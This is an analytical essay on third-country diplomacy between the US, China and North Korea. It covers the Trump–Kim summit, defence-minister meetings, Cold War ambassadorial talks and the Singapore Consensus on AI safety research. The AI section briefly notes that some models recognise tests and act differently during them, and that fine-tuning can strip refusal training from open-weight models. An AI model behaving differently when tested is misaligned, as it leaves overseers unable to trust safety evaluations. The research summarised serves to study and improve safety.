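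This construction did not violate the Singapore statement, at least on a literal reading. Trump and Kim had not agreed on a freeze, so North Korea could keep producing nuclear material while promising to "work toward" giving it up.

### Did the summit reduce the danger of war?

The case for the summit is that tensions had fallen since 2017, when North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear device and missiles that could reach the United States, and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". A year later the two leaders were exchanging compliments. Trump has always presented this change as his achievement. The day after the summit he declared that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, and in December 2026 the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that he was still promising safety for as long as he is president.

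North Korea tested no intercontinental missile for more than four years after November 2017. It also conducted no nuclear test between September 2017 and Trump's departure from office in January 2021. But Kim announced the pause in April 2018, more than seven weeks before he met Trump, so most of the easing of tension came from that spring's diplomacy, much of it conducted by South Korea. The summit probably helped to prolong the pause, because each leader now had something to lose by ending it, and suspending the exercises removed one regular cause of dispute.

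Critics respond that Kim gained prestige from having an American president travel to meet him, and gave very little in return. According to a summary in CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026), Trump has "nothing to show" for three meetings. That is unfair to the families who received remains, but it is hard to dispute as a judgement on the nuclear programme. North Korea's arsenal has at least tripled by SIPRI's estimates, and Kim's 2018 promise was weaker than the one his father's government made in 2005.

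The critics' case is weaker on what Kim received. He had already met Xi Jinping twice before he went to Singapore, so Trump was not alone in ending his isolation. Kim also did not get the sanctions relief he asked for in Hanoi. Trump's main concession was suspending military exercises, which the allies later resumed. The summit looks like a very small bargain rather than a bad one. It brought some calm when that was valuable, but left the nuclear dispute unchanged.

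### Contact in 2026, and Singapore's part in it

Kim said in February 2026 that North Korea could "get along well" with the United States if Washington accepted its nuclear status. Cole describes the American position as no concessions without full denuclearisation. Edward Howell, an Oxford researcher whom Cole interviewed, doubts that Kim would talk unless that status were recognised. The two governments' stated positions are further apart than in 2018, when both signed a statement containing the word "denuclearization". Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, has since called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and those who hope to change it "idiots", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

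Trump has tried to involve China. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that the two shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* (2026) notes that China's recent statements had moved away from emphasising that goal. On the flight home, Trump was asked about his communications with Kim and said it "doesn't matter".

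Balakrishnan went to Pyongyang on 26 and 27 May, his first visit since before the 2018 summit. North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, who had been one of its negotiators in Singapore, had invited him to mark 50 years of diplomatic relations. He also met Jo Yong Won, a close aide of Kim's who chairs the standing committee of North Korea's legislature, and the two reminisced about Kim's trip to Singapore. In *Singapore encourages North Korea to keep dialogue channels open amid global uncertainty*, Loo (2026) reports that Balakrishnan urged Choe to attend the ASEAN Regional Forum, an annual security meeting, in Manila in July. Malaysia had not invited North Korea to the previous meeting.

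South Korean media asked whether the visit signalled another summit, as the previous visit had. Balakrishnan called this speculation. He repeated that Singapore was not offering to play any role, and said of talks with Washington that "some things need time to ripen", as Mothership's *Vivian Balakrishnan recaps packed month of diplomacy* (2026) reported. The North Koreans seemed to him "not keen on any engagement externally" and focused on self-reliance and military deterrence, according to The News' *North Korea ‘not keen’ on engaging with US, South* (2026).

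When Balakrishnan went on to Seoul, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, asked Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to help create conditions for dialogue. That was close to a request for good offices, but it came from only one side. ThePrint's *Singapore’s foreign minister meets Kim Jong Un’s close aide* (2026) quotes Rachel Minyoung Lee, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, who gives another reason for caution. North Korea has been improving its relations with Southeast Asia as a whole since 2024, so a visit from a Singaporean does not necessarily signal anything about the United States.

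Later events have not contradicted Balakrishnan. In August Trump said he expected to meet Kim before the end of the year. Kim Yo Jong replied that the leaders' relationship "remains excellent" but called American policy hostile (Mack, 2026, *Trump teases potential Kim Jong Un meeting later this year*). Trump raised the idea again before he flew to the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, but came home without seeing Kim because, he said, there had been "too many meetings".

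On 1 December Kim met Xi in Beijing during a state visit. Three days later Trump told Fox News that he and Kim would meet "pretty soon", but gave no date, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just said that Trump was willing to meet Kim but "not desperate" to.

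## Where US and Chinese officials have met in third countries

American and Chinese officials often meet in third countries, even though the two countries have embassies in each other's capitals and their leaders can visit, as Trump did when he went to Beijing in May 2026. These meetings are seldom in Singapore, and no US president appears ever to have held formal talks with China's top leader there.

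The US and Chinese presidents have had two obvious opportunities to hold talks in Singapore. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao both attended the APEC summit there in November 2009, but Obama flew on to China and they held their talks in Beijing. In November 2018, five months after the Trump–Kim summit, Singapore hosted the East Asia Summit, a yearly meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump sent Vice President Mike Pence, and China sent its premier, Li Keqiang, as it usually does. Trump and Xi met about two weeks later in Buenos Aires, at the G20 summit of large economies.

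Since 2021 the US and Chinese presidents have met in third countries three times: in Indonesia in November 2022, Peru in November 2024 and South Korea in October 2025. Each time a G20 or APEC summit had brought both presidents to the country, so nobody had to choose a neutral city for them, as negotiators did for Trump and Kim.

### Defence ministers at the Shangri-La Dialogue

Singapore has mattered more for defence. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, holds a yearly security conference there, the Shangri-La Dialogue, in the hotel where Xi and Ma met in 2015. Officials from around 45 countries attend, according to The News' *China leaders skip Asia defence summit headlined by US* (2026), so the American and Chinese defence chiefs can meet without either visiting the other's country. But China often sends someone more junior. It first sent a defence minister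 in 2011 and has done so only a few times since, according to a Chinese state newspaper's account summarised by the news site Domino Theory.

| Year | Who led China's delegation | Meeting with the US defence secretary | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Almost an hour | Plans for more talks, without a date |
| 2023 | Li Shangfu, defence minister | A handshake at dinner; China refused formal talks | Nothing |
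| 2024 | Dong Jun, defence minister | About 75 minutes | Confirmation that commanders would resume telephone calls; plans for a working group on crisis communications |
| 2025 | Hu Gangfeng, a rear admiral from a military university | None | Nothing |
| 2026 | No minister; a low-level academic delegation | None | Nothing |

Garamone writes in *Austin Meets With Chinese Counterpart in Singapore* that Wei asked for the 2022 meeting only a few days beforehand. He and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, planned to talk for 30 minutes but talked for nearly twice as long, mostly about Taiwan. Austin urged China's military to make more use of crisis channels, and an American official said Wei was "responsive to that". A Chinese spokesman called the meeting a start towards normal dialogue, according to Bloomberg's *US, China Defense Chiefs Plan More Talks After Debating Taiwan* (2022).

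Less than two months later, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China cut off military communications. But Austin and Wei met again in Cambodia that November.

In 2023 the US and Chinese defence chiefs, Austin and Li, were at the same hotel and dinner in Singapore, but China would not agree to a meeting. Washington had imposed sanctions on Li in 2018 over an arms purchase from Russia, and Beijing wanted it to lift them first, according to Bloomberg's *US Says China Declined Request to Meet Austin in Singapore*. Singapore could not remove that obstacle by hosting. A Chinese general in Li's delegation told the South China Morning Post that the army had "formally rejected" the American request, and that he believed China had never before used the word "reject" in its military diplomacy with the United States. "A cordial handshake over dinner is no substitute for a substantive engagement,"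 Austin said, according to DW's *US defense chief slams China over rejected military talks* (2023).

The 2024 meeting was the most productive of the series, although leaders had already made the main decision elsewhere. Biden and Xi announced in California in November 2023 that senior commanders would resume telephone calls. US Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting* (2024) records that Austin "reaffirmed" this announcement in Singapore and welcomed the plan for a working group by the end of the year. Austin and Dong had also spoken by video six weeks earlier.

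China's account was just as positive. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, called the meeting "positive, practical and constructive", according to OPB's *U.S. and Chinese defense chiefs hold first official meeting in Singapore* (2024). Teng and Abbugao (2024) quote him as saying that military relations were "currently stopping their decline and stabilising". The commanders held their first call that September. Meeting in person may have helped the plan go ahead, but the meeting came a week after large Chinese exercises around Taiwan, so both sides had evidently already decided not to let Taiwan stop them from talking.

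In November 2024 China turned down another meeting with Austin, this time at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. Its refusals therefore don't seem to have much to do with Singapore.

### Why China's minister stopped coming

Dong skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2025, the first time since 2019 that China had not sent its minister, according to Bloomberg's *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth* (2025). He missed what could have been his first meeting with the new US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Rear Admiral Hu, who went instead, told delegates that it was normal for China to vary the rank of its representatives. Hu took part in a short panel discussion, whereas Chinese ministers had traditionally had an hour, according to Breaking Defense's *At Shangri-La, one question dominated* (2025).

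According to RSIS (2026), one explanation circulating at the time was that Beijing considered Hegseth discourteous and wanted to observe him before agreeing to a formal meeting. Domino Theory instead cites the conference's format. Speakers must answer audience questions, which makes the event unpredictable for Chinese officials.

Five months later, on 31 October 2025, Dong met Hegseth in Kuala Lumpur. They spoke for about 75 minutes on the sidelines of a meeting of Southeast Asian defence ministers, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China's Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). Trump and Xi had met in South Korea the day before, which probably made it easier for Dong to agree to meet Hegseth. Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate", according to The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with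 China after Trump-Xi meet*. The Pentagon held working-level talks with Chinese officers that December.

Dong stayed away from Singapore again in May 2026. He had already met Hegseth in China that month, during Trump's visit. *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's defence ministry confirmed the two had exchanged views there. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel in the 2026 delegation, played down the minister's absence but admitted that the delegation's level was "relatively low this time" (Malay Mail, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thought that Beijing was trying to avoid "tough questions". Other analysts said Beijing might not want to discuss Taiwan, for example, or the effect of corruption purges on China's military.

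Some analysts saw the two absences as a sign that China has grown powerful enough not to need the forum. Chong's explanation is more specific and fits better with what Dong did. Dong was willing to meet Hegseth in Kuala Lumpur and in China, where he did not have to face an hour on stage. If Chong is right, Beijing was avoiding the conference rather than Singapore or the Americans. The absences still leave Singapore without its most regular opportunity to bring the two defence chiefs together.

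### Security and trade talks elsewhere

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held six rounds of talks in third countries with his Chinese counterparts. He first met Yang Jiechi, then the Communist Party's most senior foreign policy official, and later Wang Yi. Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led a similar series of talks on trade.

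| Date | Place | Who led the talks | Main subject or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2021 | Zurich | Sullivan and Yang | Agreement in principle on a video meeting between Biden and Xi |
| 14 March 2022 | Rome | Sullivan and Yang | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 13 June 2022 | Luxembourg | Sullivan and Yang | Regional security; no agreement announced |
| 10–11 May 2023 | Vienna | Sullivan and Wang | Resuming contacts after the dispute over a Chinese balloon |
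| 16–17 September 2023 | Malta | Sullivan and Wang | Groundwork for the Biden–Xi meeting that November |
| 26–27 January 2024 | Bangkok | Sullivan and Wang | Follow-up to that meeting, including plans for the AI talks held in Geneva in May |
| 10–11 May 2025 | Geneva | Bessent and He | Large tariff cuts for 90 days |
| 9–10 June 2025 | London | Bessent and He | A framework for carrying out the Geneva deal |
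| 28–29 July 2025 | Stockholm | Bessent and He | Groundwork for extending the tariff truce |
| 14–15 September 2025 | Madrid | Bessent and He | An outline deal on the video app TikTok |
| 25–26 October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Bessent and He | An outline trade deal for Trump and Xi to consider |
| 15–16 March 2026 | Paris | Bessent and He | Preparation for Trump's visit to Beijing |

None of the 12 rounds took place in Singapore, and ten were in Europe. The negotiators never used the same city twice. Adding the presidents' three meetings and the defence ministers' four since 2021 brings the total to 19, of which Singapore hosted two. This count covers the kinds of meeting that most resemble an arranged negotiation. It leaves out foreign ministers' meetings, which often happen at regional summits, and talks between lower-ranking officials.

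The governments rarely explained their choice of city, and the White House's public summaries of Sullivan's meetings give no reason. The White House disclosed the Vienna and Malta talks only afterwards, which suggests that those places may have been chosen partly to avoid reporters. Kuala Lumpur was fairly clearly chosen because Trump was about to arrive there for a Southeast Asian summit.

Paris was a stranger choice because the delegations met at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The Standard's *US-China economic chiefs meet in Paris to clear path to Trump-Xi summit* notes that China is not a member but does not explain why the two sides met there. Beijing evidently did not insist on neutral ground. Six of the 12 rounds took place in countries that belong to NATO, the American-led military alliance.

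The results depended more on deadlines than on the setting. The Madrid round opened three days before the deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, according to Fortune's *New round of China trade talks to cover tariffs and TikTok's fate* (2025). The two sides had also recently postponed higher tariffs until 10 November, which gave them a reason to keep meeting. In Paris, the sixth round by the count in NTU's *US-China Paris talks run long* (2026), the pressure came from Trump's visit to Beijing, then planned for the end of March but eventually held in May. American officials reportedly pressed China to buy more aircraft, coal, oil and gas, and Bessent called the talks "very good", Euronews reported.

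### Geneva and Warsaw, 1955–1970

The US and Chinese governments held their longest series of talks in third countries when they had no diplomatic relations. Their ambassadors met 136 times between August 1955 and February 1970, according to the US State Department's history of the Geneva talks. The first 73 meetings were in Geneva and the remaining 63 in Warsaw.

The talks grew out of a dispute over people each country would not let leave. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans for espionage and economic crimes. Xia (2021) writes in *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*, a study based on Chinese archives, that the United States was preventing about 175 Chinese scientists and students from going home because it feared their knowledge would help China. In May 1954 both governments had delegations in Geneva for a conference on Korea and Indochina. American officials asked Humphrey Trevelyan,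 Britain's chargé d'affaires in Beijing, to raise the prisoners' cases with the Chinese. Trevelyan did so, but told them he was speaking "only as a private individual".

American and Chinese officials then talked in Geneva for about a year, mostly at consular level. In April 1955, with tension high over islands held by Taiwan, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, declared that Beijing was willing to negotiate with Washington. That July another British diplomat, Con O'Neill, brought Zhou an American proposal to raise the talks to ambassadors. O'Neill saw Zhou twice more to settle the date and the wording of a joint announcement.

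The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks* describes the role of Britain and India as "mediation". O'Neill's work at Britain's mission in Beijing, as Xia records it, was closer to good offices in the narrow sense, because he carried messages and helped arrange the talks but proposed no terms for the dispute itself. Switzerland had an even smaller role than Singapore did in 2018, because the ambassadors met in the United Nations' Palais des Nations.

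Geneva was convenient because the lower-level talks were already being held there. Beijing had hoped to move on quickly to a meeting of foreign ministers, but that meeting never took place. It preferred New Delhi as the venue, though it would have accepted Geneva.

### The only agreement

The ambassadors, U. Alexis Johnson for the United States and Wang Bingnan for China, reached their only agreement on 10 September 1955, after six weeks of talks. Each government recognised that the other's civilians were entitled to go home and promised to help them do so "expeditiously". India would assist Chinese people in the United States, and Britain would assist Americans in China.

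In preparation, China released 11 captured American airmen the day before the talks opened. But Xia finds that Chinese leaders did not want to free all the remaining prisoners at once, because they feared Washington would then end the talks. They told Wang to link early releases to each prisoner's conduct and to better relations between the two countries. The ambassadors were still arguing about how to carry out the agreement long after announcing it.

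Beijing hoped regular contact would lead to higher-level meetings and, eventually, diplomatic recognition, while Johnson recalled that the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him to keep the talks going as long as possible. The two sides discussed renouncing force, relaxing trade restrictions and exchanging journalists, but agreed on none. By 1957 they were meeting only once a month.

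The talks lapsed that December, when Washington moved Johnson to another post and tried to continue with a less senior diplomat. China refused and, on 30 June 1958, gave the Americans 15 days to name another ambassador. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that Washington was already considering a move to Warsaw but delayed its approach to avoid appearing to obey an ultimatum. The note does not explain the choice of Warsaw, but it was probably practical, since Wang was China's ambassador to Poland and the new American negotiator, Jacob Beam, was the US ambassador there.

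The US and Chinese ambassadors first met in Warsaw's Myślewicki Palace on 15 September 1958, where the Polish host wished the delegations successful talks, according to Przystanek Historia's *Rozmowy ambasadorów ChRL i Stanów Zjednoczonych w Warszawie 1958–1970*. Poland was a communist ally of the Soviet Union, so the United States was accepting a host from the other side of the Cold War. For a long series of routine meetings, having both ambassadors in the same city apparently mattered more than neutrality.

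### The channel in a crisis

When the talks resumed, China had been shelling the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen for three weeks. Time's *Negotiation in Warsaw* reported that Beam demanded an immediate ceasefire and Wang demanded that Taiwan's troops leave the offshore islands. A week later Wang presented a draft announcement on easing tension in the Taiwan Strait, which Beam reported to Washington in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*. They did not agree on a text, but the most dangerous phase of the crisis ended in October.

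Historians disagree about how much the talks contributed. The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) credits them with helping to prevent a direct military confrontation by letting each side find out what the other intended. Ramcharan (2018), in *Sino-American Preventive Diplomacy During the Cold War*, gives more weight to American reconnaissance flights and to the air-to-air missiles that Washington supplied to Taiwan. Both coincided with the talks, so it is difficult to say whether they or the talks mattered more.

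The evidence from 1962 is better. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was talking about invading the mainland, and Beijing moved large forces to the coast opposite the island. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, reactivated the Warsaw channel to tell China that Washington would not support an invasion. On 22 June, Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat, gave the Soviet ambassador the same assurance and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, said that the American ambassador in Warsaw, John Cabot, would tell Wang the next day. Ramcharan cites the historian Michael Schaller's judgement that both Mao Zedong and Chiang then "stepped back from the brink".

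The message was useful because it was simple and Beijing had reason to want it. Washington needed China only to believe Cabot, not to agree to anything. That was much easier than settling the status of Taiwan, on which the Chinese Foreign Ministry says the talks made no progress. Wang said in 1964 that the two sides had few other opportunities to meet but "understood each other quite well".

During the Vietnam War, American diplomats in Warsaw told their Chinese counterparts several times that the United States did not intend to destroy North Vietnam or attack China. The Chinese replied that they would limit their intervention as long as American forces did neither. China also used other channels. In April 1965 Zhou asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to carry a warning to Washington. When Ayub Khan's trip was postponed, Zhou repeated the warning to an Indonesian minister, and China's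 foreign minister gave it to a British diplomat in Beijing, who passed it on. President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser forwarded it to him on 4 June.

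## The 2025 meeting of AI researchers in Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 AI researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. Americans and Chinese took part, but nobody was there to negotiate for either government. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), came out of the meeting 12 days later.

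The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries, organised the meeting with support from the digital ministry. It had planned a one-day exchange among 50 experts, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*. The official list, *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), has 111 entries.

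The conference was deliberately timed to fall between two AI summits. The United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration at the first, in Paris in February 2025, and the next, in India, was a year away. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the conference, said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Singapore therefore sought this meeting itself, unlike the Trump–Kim summit.

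### Who came, and for whom they spoke

Contributors came from most of the leading American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and some were senior, such as Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Others came from MIT, Stanford, the University of California at Berkeley and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the US government.

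The Chinese participants worked at Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. None worked for a Chinese AI company, which was a serious gap because firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of China's strongest models and would have to apply whatever the researchers recommended.

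Davies writes that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, which makes the event sound more official than it was. People from the AI safety institutes or offices of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were there, as were officials from several Singaporean agencies. But the list includes no US federal agency and no Chinese ministry.

According to a note beside the list, contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", so nothing Heidecke accepted bound OpenAI. Personal and official views are harder to separate for the Chinese participants, because the state funds most of their institutes, but a scientist at a state academy still does not speak for the foreign ministry. Some officials attended, which made the conference look like Track 1.5, but between the United States and China it was closer to Track 2.

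### How they wrote the text

An eight-member planning committee prepared a first draft. Three members came from Berkeley and MIT, two from Tsinghua, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from a Singaporean university. The committee relied heavily on existing work, above all the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also used research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments.

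The committee sent the draft to all participants and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. Five people coordinated the writing, including two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee. Song and colleagues do not mention a vote or a signing, so "consensus" seems to mean the points that the drafters judged most participants shared.

Two decisions made agreement easier. The drafters covered only technical research, not AI policy, so they avoided arguing about export controls on chips or who should regulate AI companies. They also agreed on what to study without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They acknowledge that experts disagree widely about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems, with some considering it implausible and others likely.

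### The three research areas

**Assessing risk** means working out how severe and how likely a harm is, preferably before a company releases a system. One open problem is how outsiders can test a model without learning its secrets. Ideally, the evaluator could not copy the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer could not see which tests the evaluator runs and prepare for them. Researchers know such arrangements are possible, but they still have to build them and decide how much access each kind of test needs. A solution would help any two rivals that wanted to check each other's systems.

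**Building trustworthy systems** covers the stage before release, including how to protect models whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can often undo that protection with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. Nobody has a reliable defence. The Chinese developers missing from the conference had a particular stake in this problem, since several of them publish their models' parameters.

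**Controlling systems after deployment** means monitoring them and intervening when something goes wrong. One proposal is to build controls into computing hardware, so that the provider knows who is running what, where and at what scale, and can block work that fails an authentication check. Song and colleagues suggest that this could help verify compliance with international agreements, and see engineering as the main obstacle. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each government to accept monitoring equipment in its own data centres, which is a political problem that the drafters had excluded.

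The text also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing what they learn. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. In AI, competitors could share reports of serious incidents and warnings that a new system could help criminals, although the text adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

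### The second meeting

IMDA brought the researchers together again from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to its *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. They met on Sentosa, the island where Trump had met Kim. The new edition appeared in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
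| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and others |
| Committee | 8 members, 2 from Chinese organisations | 14 members, 5 from Chinese organisations |
| IMDA officials | 2 of 5 writing coordinators | 1 committee member, 2 of 7 writing coordinators and part of the secretariat |
| Research areas | Assessment, development, control | The same three, plus society's resilience to failures and misuse |

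The arrival of the Chinese companies was the most important change. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also took part, which brought the meeting a little closer to the Chinese government. The secretariat now consisted of Singapore's IMDA, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

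The text had also become more urgent. In 2025 the drafters wrote that AI systems were not yet capable enough for people to lose control of them. A year later, Bengio and colleagues called behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", partly because some models can recognise tests and act differently during them. They also added a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. It sets out ten principles for managing agents and compares guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

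They also addressed governments more directly. They noted that leaders of the main AI powers would meet that year, and argued that it was in those leaders' interest to agree on sharing information and cooperating on research. But they still described the Singapore Consensus as "not a policy document".

### What governments did with it

Official references to the first edition are few and mostly come from Singapore. On 28 May 2025 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, chaired a closed meeting of ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations. According to her *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), published by the digital ministry (MDDI), participants acknowledged the text as important for "future global conversations". They made no commitment to fund or carry out any of the research.

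In December 2025, Singapore and the European Union reviewed their digital partnership. MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025) reaffirms an existing arrangement on AI safety but does not mention the Singapore Consensus. The moderator of a panel of ministers and officials brought it up in February 2026, according to the transcript in Teo's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have cited either edition of the Consensus in an official text.

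In her speech opening the 2026 conference (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*), Teo (2026) said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and a local group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, to link the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She also welcomed "offers of funding" for the research but did not name a donor or an amount. Teo spoke at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva that July, but GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* does not report that any other government endorsed the Singapore Consensus.

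Singapore then made two proposals that would require more from states. On 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan proposed a treaty on AI safety at the UN General Assembly (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries start an AI incident reporting pilot (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026). The 2025 text had listed incident reporting as an area of mutual interest, but there is no evidence that Wong's idea came from it.

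Singapore has also organised joint testing, though not between Americans and Chinese. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a page from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes a study with the institute's South Korean counterpart on whether AI agents can do routine work without leaking confidential data, and a challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, names China but not the United States among the countries involved in another such regional challenge.

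### More than a host

Singapore stayed out of the substance of the Trump–Kim talks in 2018. For the AI conference, it chose the subject, invited the participants and helped write the text, although outside researchers supplied most of the content. This was a much larger role than hosting, but it was not mediation, because the participants were not in a dispute and had no authority to settle one.

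Singapore also had more at stake in the AI meeting than in the Trump–Kim meeting. It was not a party to the dispute over North Korea's weapons, but it wants to become a centre for AI and cannot outspend larger countries. Teo told the 2026 conference that safety was "a vital aspect of our value proposition". This interest need not bias Singapore towards Washington or Beijing, but it does give the country a reason to present these meetings as successes.

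Singapore is arguably a better intermediary on AI than it was on Korea. Its officials have worked on two editions of the meeting with leading researchers from the US and China, so they know the technical problems and whom to call. They had no comparable expertise when they hosted Trump and Kim. The growth in Chinese participation between 2025 and 2026 also suggests that people in China found the first meeting worthwhile, or at least harmless.

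Sceptics can reply that experts agree easily when their governments give up nothing, and the organisers come close to conceding this. Bengio and colleagues write that a shared research agenda serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", and Tegmark told Davies that the companies "don't have to share their secret sauce". Both meant this as encouragement, but it also means that the two editions cannot show whether Washington and Beijing would accept anything that restricted their own companies or exposed them to inspection.

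Researchers also didn't need to meet in Singapore to agree. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" alongside China's main AI conference in July 2025, calling for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. Singapore may be easier for employees of American companies to visit, and the text from the Singapore meeting is far more detailed, but it was clearly not unusual for researchers to be willing to sign such a statement.

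Agreements that require few concessions can still be useful, although the sceptics are right about what the Singapore Consensus proves. In 1993 Wang and Koo also left the political questions aside, and their agreement on checking certificates outlasted several breakdowns in relations. But they led two organisations that could put it into practice the next month, while nobody is responsible for carrying out the Singapore Consensus. For example, if the United States and China wanted to share incident reports, each would first have to name an office to send and receive them.

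## Where the United States and China have held their AI talks

The American and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geneva is still the only place in a third country that they have chosen specifically for AI talks. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for sharing incident reports.

| Date | Place | Occasion | Who led | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
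| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Separate meeting on AI | White House and State Department officials; China's foreign ministry | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Lima | APEC summit | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump's state visit | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Trade talks | Bessent and He | First session of the dialogue; American proposal for an alert system |
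| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Xi's state visit | Trump and Xi | Agreement on an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | APEC summit | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military AI, by the American account |

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Six months later, mid-level officials met in Geneva for a day. According to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), both governments had "set the bar low" and expected no tangible result. Neither seems to have explained why they chose Geneva, but both have missions to the United Nations there, so convenience is a plausible reason.

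Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The United States sent technical experts to talk about military uses of AI, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls this a "mismatch" in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's ministries of science and of industry, its state planning commission and its internet regulator also seem to have taken part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

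The mismatch therefore had more to do with who was in charge and what each side wanted. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with the United States, which were partly about the climate and partly about keeping the wider relationship stable. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Simply holding the meeting could be enough for a Chinese diplomat, but not for an American specialist who had come to discuss particular dangers.

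The two sides also disagreed about the agenda. The American officials had come to talk about safety, but China used the meeting to complain about being denied technology. China's official account of the meeting mentioned its "stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI, which RSIS takes to mean American export controls on advanced chips.

### Why there was no second round in Geneva

RSIS warned a week after the meeting that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's position at the State Department survived the change of government in January 2025. Someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue recalled that the team "didn't seem particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

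The change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials did not hold another round in the eight months he remained in office after the Geneva meeting. The mismatch and the quarrel over chips probably account for some of that delay. The American election may also have contributed, since Chinese officials had little reason to put effort into a channel that the next president might close. Meeting in a different neutral city would not have solved any of these problems.

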